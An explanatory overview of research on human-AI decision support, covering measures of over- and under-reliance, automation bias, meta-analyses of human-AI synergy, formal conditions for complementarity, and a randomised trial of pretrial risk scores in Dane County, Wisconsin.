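# Human-AI teams and decision support: how users, tools and their interaction shape final decisions

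## What is algorithmic decision support, and what counts as relying on it too much?

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a prediction, a recommendation or an analysis to a person, who then makes the final decision and is usually accountable for the result. The software may be a statistical formula that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, an image classifier that marks a suspicious patch on a scan, or a language model that answers a caseworker's question. Researchers judge the outcome against two baselines: the person working without the tool (human alone) and the tool working without the person (AI alone).

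A study of knee scans, first published in 2023, shows how researchers break such a decision into steps. Twelve radiologists from Italian hospitals judged whether MRI scans showed a knee lesion. For each scan, the radiologist recorded a diagnosis unaided, saw a diagnosis from an AI system, and then recorded a final one, either keeping or changing the original answer. The researchers simulated the AI and set its answers so that about 80% were right. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, and *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the results for 1,548 decisions.

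The person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. When a diagnosis is a yes or a no, a radiologist and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | In plain words | Kind of reliance | Knee decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | A shared mistake stands | Over-reliance, on the broad count only | 82 |
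| wrong | wrong | right | The person drops a shared mistake | Appropriate, on the broad count only | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Good advice refused | Under-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | Good advice taken | Appropriate | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | Bad advice taken | Over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | Bad advice refused | Appropriate | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | The person drops a shared right answer | Under-reliance, on the broad count only | 11 |
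| right | right | right | A shared right answer stands | Appropriate, on the broad count only | 947 |

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong. Researchers disagree about whether to count the rows in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The broad count includes them, because it looks only at whether the final decision followed the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue for a stricter count that keeps only the four middle rows, where the two disagreed. If the AI merely repeats what the person already thought, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten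 using the broad count and ten using the strict one. The other two used a scheme that names all eight rows and gives "over-reliance" a different meaning, so that a person who rightly gives way to the AI shows "beneficial over-reliance".

The choice of count can reverse the conclusion about the same people. On the broad count, the knee radiologists ended up agreeing with 34% of the wrong advice and going against 20% of the right advice, so over-reliance looks like the bigger problem. On the strict count, they gave in to wrong advice in 9% of the cases where they had started out right and refused correct advice in 84% of the cases where they had started out wrong, so under-reliance looks like the bigger problem. The strict count better shows how the advice changed their decisions, since the 82 shared mistakes would have happened without any AI. A hospital that relies on its radiologists to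 catch the software's errors should still care about those 82, because the radiologists failed to catch them.

Judging reliance by how a case turned out can also count sensible decisions as over-reliance. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, the person is right half the time, and nothing about a case hints at when the tool has failed. It makes sense for the person to always follow the tool, but one case in a hundred will then be recorded as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for random errors. They intend their case-by-case standard for errors with some pattern that a person could in principle learn to spot. A raw count of over-reliance therefore combines avoidable and unavoidable mistakes.

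### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

The order of events in the knee study comes from older research on advice between people. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the "judge") makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a revised one. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley used this design in 1995. AI researchers later used the same procedure with a machine as the advisor.

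When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 coats next month, a forecasting tool predicts 300, and the manager revises the forecast to 240. The manager moved 40 coats toward a prediction that was 100 coats away, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the manager ignores the tool and 1 if the manager fully adopts its prediction. It can also fall below 0, if the manager moves away from the advice, or rise above 1, if the manager overshoots it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the manager had started at 298 and settled on 295, the weight would be −1.5, although the forecast hardly changed.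 Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues print the formula with absolute values in both the numerator and the denominator. Their version gives +1.5 for the same change, so a small move away from the advice looks like overshooting it.

When people receive advice, they tend to move less than half of the way from their own opinion to the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those whose description suggested high quality. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) had already found that people give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and that more knowledgeable people discount advice more. These averages don't show how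 individuals respond, because a mean of 37% could come from everyone moving 37% of the way, or from 37% of people adopting the advice outright while the rest ignore it.

Yes-or-no decisions have no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues use two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. For the knee radiologists, the rates are 16% (46 of 284) and 91% (202 of 223).

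Schemmer and colleagues measured the same rates in an online experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Among the 100 participants who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gave them enough errors to study, but it also meant that participants received much less accurate advice than the classifier normally gives, and they were given no figure for its accuracy.

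All of this depends on knowing the user's first judgement, because agreement with the AI can overstate its influence. In the knee study, 1,096 final diagnoses (71%) matched the AI's, but in 1,029 of these the radiologist had given the same diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and only 67 were changes of mind. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes the same point about numerical estimates, where a final estimate close to the model's may reflect a large revision or none at all.

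Instead of asking for first judgements, an experimenter can randomly assign people to work with or without the tool. Comparing the groups shows whether the tool helps on average, but not which decisions the advice changed, or whether a small average gain conceals many corrected mistakes and almost as many new ones. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined used a procedure of two or more steps. Asking for a first judgement makes an experiment somewhat less realistic, because many workplace tools display their answer at once, and a person who has already committed to a diagnosis may treat advice differently from one who has not.

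### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that the person with the tool does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with the tool does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The knee radiologists were right 76.3% of the time on their first judgement and 77.3% after seeing the advice. That is augmentation, although with twelve radiologists such a small gain may be due to chance. It is well short of synergy, because the simulated AI was right 80.2% of the time, so the radiologists would have made fewer errors by copying it on every scan.

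In another of the seven clinical studies that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi analyse, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool. Their first judgements were right 76.9% of the time, the tool was right 72.9% of the time, and the final decisions were right 80.2% of the time, which is synergy. When their first judgement was right and the tool's advice was wrong, the endoscopists switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time, far more often than the radiologists did. They made up for this by accepting 77% of the correct advice that contradicted a wrong first judgement. The tasks and tools differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results show that a low rate of over-reliance is not enough to conclude that a tool is being used well. The formal conditions for synergy depend on how the person resolves disagreements with the AI.

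### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. This distinction, in most of the literature, comes from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, who described trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. Conversely, a doctor may trust a tool and still reject its recommendation for a particular patient.

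Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a survey of users' trust in a product gives only limited information about how much they rely on it.

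Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one explanation for it. The term refers to a tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied airline pilots, gave the standard definition in 1998, in which the cue serves as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, illustrate from the cockpit:

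- An error of commission is following a wrong instruction. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist a quarter of pilots made the same mistake, so automation made an existing error much more common.
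- An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came. A pilot relying on the autopilot does not correct a drift in altitude, even though the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan.

The judge-advisor design is much better at catching errors of commission than errors of omission. It requires people to examine every case before they see any advice, but errors of omission typically happen because nobody examined the case.

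Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that evidence against the automated cue must have been available. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction when no instrument contradicts it has relied on wrong advice but has not shown automation bias. Their definition would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Other definitions are broader. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a phrase quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). That wording also covers a clerk who approves correct recommendations without reading them.

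Automation bias can occur even with simple software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count the British Post Office scandal as a case of it. Those in charge trusted the figures from a faulty accounting system, which used no AI, over substantial evidence that they were wrong. This led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, interface and accountability.

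### Two older lines of research

The study of over- and under-reliance grew out of work on aircraft, control rooms and alarms. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines terms that researchers still use. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, and an alarm catches every danger but also goes off in 1% of safe cases, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and people will start to ignore them. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people left in it. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers who never handle a case are partly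 to blame for bad reliance.

The other, older line began with prediction. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the recorded facts. He concluded that the formula usually did at least as well. He also described an exception that has shaped the argument since. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The broken leg is private information, meaning a fact that is available to the person but not to the algorithm.

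A person who overrides the tool, meaning that their final decision departs from its recommendation, is in effect claiming to have seen something it missed. The knee radiologists kept their own diagnosis 440 times when the AI disagreed, and they were right to do so in 202 of those cases.

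## Do a person and an algorithm together decide better than either alone?

People usually decide better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but usually not as well as the person or the algorithm, whichever is better, would have done alone. Much of the evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task.

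The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Values of 0.2 and 0.5 usually count as small and medium. On average, the combination performed better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. It performed worse than the human or the algorithm alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average.

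That average mixes two opposite results. The combination outperformed both the human and the AI, by 0.46, when the human alone was better than the AI alone, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI alone was better. Synergy is harder to achieve when the AI is better because people then have to overtake a stronger partner, whereas people who already outperform the AI need only improve on their own score. People working with a stronger AI still improved a lot (by 0.74 over the human alone), but did not match the AI.

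One research team repeated an experiment on different tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always copying its answers. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though neither experiment tested this directly.

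The synergy score also varied with the kind of task. It was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The creation figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This may be because creation tasks are easier to split, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person simply received the AI's input and made the final decision.

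### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers and other predictive models, so the same team did a second meta-analysis on generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. AI agents find the papers, read them, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new studies appear. The two meta-analyses have hardly any studies in common, but their main results are similar.

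| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Mostly predictive AI | Generative AI only |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |
| Task type | Losses in decision tasks, possible gains in creation tasks | AI's lead over humans was wider in decision tasks; the two performed about alike in creation tasks |
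| Explanations from the AI | No significant effect | Linked to more augmentation |
| Division of labour | No significant effect, but only 4 effect sizes | Linked to more augmentation and more synergy |

The lower synergy score does not show that combinations are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (the newer interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18). The score is also less certain than the size of the database suggests, because fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and these came from only 54 experiments. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the score shrank to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative.

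The evidence on explanations and division of labour is weaker still. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that split a task between person and AI may also differ from the rest in other ways, so something other than the split may have helped. The researchers treat these results as ideas for new experiments.

Both meta-analyses probably overstate augmentation somewhat, because smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone. This pattern can arise when researchers publish successes but not failures. The synergy results showed no significant sign of it. In both meta-analyses, results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular tool's effect.

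The update is also limited to peer-reviewed papers. Because review often takes months or years, many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. The update's automated process can make mistakes too. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, but they describe this as a sanity check.

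### Disagreements decide the result

A person and an AI can each be right most of the time and still do worse together than the AI would alone. Campagner and colleagues explain how, by looking at the cases in which the two disagree. For yes-or-no decisions, they set out two conditions:

- Human correction: when the person overrides the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right.
- Algorithmic correction: when the person switches to the AI's answer, the person's first answer was wrong more often than it was right.

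In symbols, let X be the truth, H the person's first judgement, A the AI's advice and F the final decision. The two conditions are:

$$\Pr(A \neq X \mid F = H \neq A) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$\Pr(H \neq X \mid F = A \neq H) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. People do sometimes abandon shared answers, so the general theorem has to count those cases as well. Write each case as three digits, for the first judgement, the advice and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then $p_{101}$ is the share of cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person rightly kept their answer. Synergy occurs exactly when both of these hold:

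$$p_{101} - p_{010} > p_{110} - p_{001}$$

$$p_{011} - p_{100} > p_{110} - p_{001}$$

In the first line, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI, and in the second, they are more accurate than the person's first judgements. The first line is derived by subtracting the number of correct AI answers from the number of correct final decisions. Cases that both the AI and the final decision got right cancel out, leaving good overrides minus bad ones, adjusted for the shared answers that the person dropped. The theorem therefore shows where accuracy was gained or lost after the decisions are made, but not how to override the AI well.

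The knee study from the previous section and the colorectal endoscopy study show the calculation at work.

| Number of decisions | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the AI, rightly (101) | 202 | 954 |
| Overrode the AI, wrongly (010) | 238 | 251 |
| Net gain from overrides | −36 | +703 |
| Switched to the AI, rightly (011) | 46 | 827 |
| Switched to the AI, wrongly (100) | 21 | 540 |
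| Net gain from switches | +25 | +287 |
| Shared right answers dropped (110) | 11 | 173 |
| Shared wrong answers dropped (001) | 1 | 245 |
| Net loss from dropping shared answers | 10 | −72 |
| Final decisions compared with the AI alone | −46 | +775 |
| Final decisions compared with first judgements | +15 | +359 |

The radiologists' small improvement came from switches, whose net gain of 25 outweighed the 10 correct answers lost by dropping shared ones. Harmful overrides were the main reason they still finished behind the AI. Accepting just 47 of the 238 pieces of good advice they refused would have put them ahead of it. (The counts sum to 1,548, although twelve radiologists judging 120 lesions each would have made 1,440 decisions. Campagner and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

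The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 507 cases and were right in 223 of them (44%). When they overrode the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 46% of the time, barely better than the roughly 44% expected if they had chosen at random which answers to keep. The endoscopists were right in 58% of their disagreements with the AI but in 79% of their overrides, so they had some ability to tell which of their own answers to keep.

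### The "dominance trap"

Synergy appeared in three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In those three, the clinicians' first judgements were slightly more accurate than the AI, while in the other four the AI was more accurate. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction failed only in the four without synergy. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI may discourage people from correcting its mistakes.

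Their counts support the pattern but not this explanation. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians overrode the algorithm too often rather than too rarely. Those who were initially wrong rejected 59% to 84% of its correct advice, while those who were initially right followed 9% to 15% of its wrong advice.

In three studies from one large project, European clinicians judged videos of the gut with a simulated AI. When their first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they rejected the advice about two thirds of the time in each study (63%, 66% and 66%). The clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone only in the study on ulcerative colitis. It was also the only one in which the clinicians' first judgements were more accurate than the AI (83% against 80%). Rejecting good advice at a similar rate did less damage where the clinicians had less to learn from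 the AI.

This suggests a simpler account of why people do badly with a stronger AI, which is that they start from their own answer and give it up only when they feel unsure. That works well when their answer is usually the better one. When the AI is usually right, they would do better to start from its answer and depart from it only with a good reason. The results for hotel reviews and bird images fit this account. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, the AI would have been right in 69% of the hotel reviews that only one of them got right, while the person would have been right in 61% of such bird images.

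Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, and the results could also depend on whether the AI was real or simulated. Both studies with a real AI tool showed synergy, compared with one of the five with a simulated AI. Clinicians may be able to recognise the kinds of scan that a real tool gets wrong, but when researchers invent an AI's mistakes, there may be no such pattern to recognise.

### Where a gain can come from

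If the person and the AI make the same mistakes, skill in settling their disagreements won't help. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why their mistakes might differ. One may have information that the other lacks, or they may process the same information differently.

Meehl's broken leg is the classic case of private information. Campagner and colleagues formalize private information as the requirement that the person is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, both when the condition is present and when it is absent. This is much weaker than human correction, because such cases only have to exist. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 predictions and 20 of them fail because of a broken leg. A person who spots all 20 but also overrides 30 correct predictions, because of exceptions that turn out not to matter, ends up with ten more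 errors than the formula alone.

Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of private information on estimates of house prices. They trained a simple statistical model on each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Then 101 people recruited online estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw the model's predictions and adjusted them. About half of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have. The table gives the average error.

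| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photographs | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With photographs | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

The combination was significantly better than the AI alone when people saw photographs, but the small improvement without photographs could easily be chance. Even with photographs, people on their own were much less accurate than the AI, so a weaker partner can improve the result if it has different information. Picking the closer of the two estimates for every house would have reduced the AI's error, and participants achieved 45% of that reduction with photographs and 34% without.

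Their second experiment gave the person and the AI the same information. In it, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into categories such as bear, boat and oven, with advice from one of two image classifiers. The researchers had trained an ordinary classifier in the usual way and a complementary one to do well on images that people find hard. Each classifier got four of the 15 images wrong. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate fell to 24.7% with the ordinary classifier and to 14.6% with the complementary one.

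Two equally accurate tools can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the same people. But the experiment doesn't show what such training would achieve in practice, because the researchers chose the 15 images so that the two classifiers would be equally accurate. Over the full set of test images, the complementary classifier was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%.

Those photographs came from an earlier study, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), which measured how much the mistakes of people and machines overlap. It compared 28,997 classifications by 145 people with those of five image-recognition networks. The estimated correlation between a person's judgements and a network's was about 0.4, lower than between two people (about 0.7) or two networks (0.65 to 0.75).

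Because of this variety, adding a network to a person could improve accuracy more than adding a second person, even if the network was less accurate than the person. This worked only when the difference in accuracy was within a fairly narrow range. If one partner was much more accurate than the other, two of the more accurate kind did better than a mixed pair. Lower correlation between the partners would widen this range, but it would still have limits. The study shows what is possible under good conditions, because a statistical model combined the two sets of answers using the confidence of each, so no person had to decide which to believe.

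### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that giving the person and the algorithm fixed weights in every decision cannot produce synergy in their model, meaning a lower overall error than either achieves alone. They assume that, for each kind of case, the combined error lies somewhere between the person's error and the algorithm's. With fixed weights, the overall error must then lie between the two overall errors, so it cannot be lower than both. Synergy is also impossible in the model if one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case.

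A person and an algorithm together can decide better than either alone only if the person's influence on the decision varies from case to case. In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and two kinds of patient are equally common. The numbers are average errors, measured in grades.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor's share of the say | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
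| First kind of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of patient | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Here the doctor's judgment gets most of the weight for the patients the doctor assesses better, and the combined error of 0.45 is below both averages. Equal weights for every patient would have given an error of 0.625, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. The contrast between the two kinds of patient also has to be large enough. If the doctor's errors were 1.0 and 0.5, and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, the averages would be the same as before. But with the same weights, the combined error would be 0.53, which is higher than the algorithm's average, so there would be no synergy.

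The general condition, when the algorithm has the lower average error, is:

$$(H - A)\cdot \mathrm{E}[w] < \mathrm{Cov}(w,\ \delta_a - \delta_h)$$

In this formula, H and A are now the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and w is the weight given to the person's judgment. $\delta_h$ and $\delta_a$ are the amounts by which each partner's error on a given kind of case exceeds its own average. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the weaker partner, and the right side is the error removed by giving that weight where it helps. In the table, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 is added and 0.175 is removed, so the team's average error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's.

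Despite the overall gain, the combination does worse than the doctor alone for the second kind of patient, with an error of 0.46 grades instead of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, a system with synergy can't have a lower error than the person alone for every kind of case. To help with every kind, the algorithm would have to be better than the person at every kind, and then synergy would be impossible. This becomes a question of fairness if the patients who don't benefit share a sex or an ethnicity.

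The assumption behind these proofs does not always hold. For three of the 15 houses in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the combined estimates were on average more accurate than either the person's or the model's. This can happen when one estimate is too high and the other too low.

Another natural idea is to follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this can fail even when both partners are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. An invented example makes the problem visible. A doctor and an algorithm assess the same 200 patients. Each gives 100 of them a 90% chance of being ill, and 90 of those are ill. Each gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of those are ill. Their assessments overlap like this:

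| Assessments | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Both say 40% | 90 | 40 |
| Doctor says 90%, algorithm says 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Doctor says 40%, algorithm says 90% | 10 | 0 |

If any estimate above 50% counts as a diagnosis of illness, the doctor and the algorithm each diagnose 150 patients correctly on their own. Following whichever is more confident gives the wrong diagnosis in all 20 cases where they disagree, leaving only 140 correct. Their 90% estimates are each accurate on average, but badly wrong for the patients on whom they disagree.

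The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging and majority votes. Any such rule that never does worse than the less accurate partner must, in effect, always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain and right. A hospital could therefore safely let an algorithm decide and have a doctor overrule only obvious mistakes, provided that the doctor is completely certain, not just 95% sure, and is never wrong when certain.

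The theorem rules out guaranteed synergy, but synergy is still possible. Combining judgements can work reliably if the partners' errors are independent, or if someone has learned from past cases how their errors are related. In the invented example, records would show that the patients they disagree about are always healthy. A rule that used this fact would be right about 160 patients, more than either partner alone. Some systems learn from such records which cases to send to a person. But a person who sees only a percentage on a screen, and never finds out how past disagreements ended, has no assurance that the errors are independent and no way to learn how they are related.

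### Is synergy the right test?

Vaccaro and colleagues defend synergy as the standard because, if a combination doesn't outperform both the person and the algorithm, an organisation could use the better of the two alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) similarly points out that people can improve by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are, which makes it unclear why they should be involved at all, except for legal or ethical reasons.

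In *Peer Review Information*, published by Nature Human Behaviour, a referee of an early version of Vaccaro and colleagues' work objected that comparing average performance misses rare but serious errors. Hospitals and courts often keep people involved because they worry about such errors, the referee argued. Even if an AI writes code faster and better than most programmers, an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

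In reply, the researchers added a separate analysis of augmentation, which they consider the right measure when law, ethics or safety prevents full automation. They also agreed that including a person may be worthwhile even when average accuracy is lower, and suggested measures that weight each error by how serious its consequences are.

The objection combines two points that need different answers. If accuracy is the wrong measure, researchers can change the measure and still test for synergy. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and one of them is as harmful as 100 ordinary errors. A reviewer who prevents that one but adds 20 ordinary errors lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.1%. Measured in ordinary errors, however, total harm falls from 109 to 29, so the combination does better than the AI alone. Experiments would have to test whether real reviewers catch the most harmful errors,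 because average accuracy alone can't show this.

If the law requires a person to decide, the AI cannot be used alone, so the tool is worth having if it provides augmentation, meaning that people decide better with it than without it. The AI's own score is still useful because it can show how much more people could gain from the tool, as it did for the knee radiologists.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose treating a record of synergy as only one sign among several that a way of working is reliable. Synergy is a relative standard, so a poor doctor and a poor tool can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if they still do badly. It is also known only after the outcomes are in, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the next patient, and it may disappear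 after a software update. They would also have researchers report the size of the gain and the time, effort and training it required, since a tiny improvement may not justify hours of extra checking.

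## What happens when judges, caseworkers and managers are given a risk score?

Judges who see a risk score shift their decisions somewhat towards its recommendation, but field studies have mostly found no clear improvement in outcomes. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to cause or suffer harm, to help an official decide whether to step in. Most of the evidence comes from American courts, and the rest from child-protection agencies and employers.

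Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial on a promise to return, require a deposit of money (cash bail) for release or keep them in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use, calculates its scores from the person's age, criminal history and current charge. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

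Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas and are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. If one defendant goes on to misbehave and another does not, a tool in this range gives the first a higher score about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

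### The missing outcomes

A court learns whether a defendant would misbehave if released only when the defendant goes free. If the judge sets bail that the defendant cannot pay, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the knee study, by contrast, the researchers knew the right answer for every scan.

Researchers can see whether people are arrested after release only if a judge released them. This makes it hard to compare judges, because a judge who jails anyone remotely risky will have few arrests among the people released. It also makes it hard to test an algorithm, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges kept in jail, and no one knows whether those people would have been arrested.

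Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with the problem by using a randomised trial that ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Judges saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The researchers counted two kinds of wrong decision: releasing without cash bail a person who then misbehaves, which the court can observe, and setting cash bail for a person who would have behaved well without it, which nobody can observe.

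Random assignment solves half of the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges without the score release 600 people who go on to behave well, and judges with the score release 620. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well if released, but the number should be about the same in both. The judges with the score must therefore have set unnecessary bail for 20 fewer people. In symbols, let $U$ be the number of unnecessary bail decisions and $G$ the number of people released who behaved well:

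$$U_{\text{with score}} - U_{\text{without score}} = G_{\text{without score}} - G_{\text{with score}}$$

This compares the human alone with the human and the AI together, but the PSA did not decide any hearing alone. To include the AI alone, the researchers looked at where its recommendations differed from the judges' decisions. If both chose cash bail, they were right or wrong together, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. If the PSA recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is on record. A needed outcome is missing only when the PSA recommended release and the judge set bail. The researchers calculated the result twice, assuming the worst and then the best about these people, to get a range for the difference between the judges and the PSA.

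### What the Wisconsin trial found

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, from interim data on around 40% of the trial's cases. "Release" in the table means release without cash bail, although some people given cash bail pay it and go home too.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended bail, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
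| PSA recommended release, judge chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it about 75% of the time, but judges who had not seen it made the same choice in about 70% of cases, so the PSA changed the outcome in only about one case in 18. Some of these changes were towards cash bail and others away from it, so its overall use stayed almost the same.

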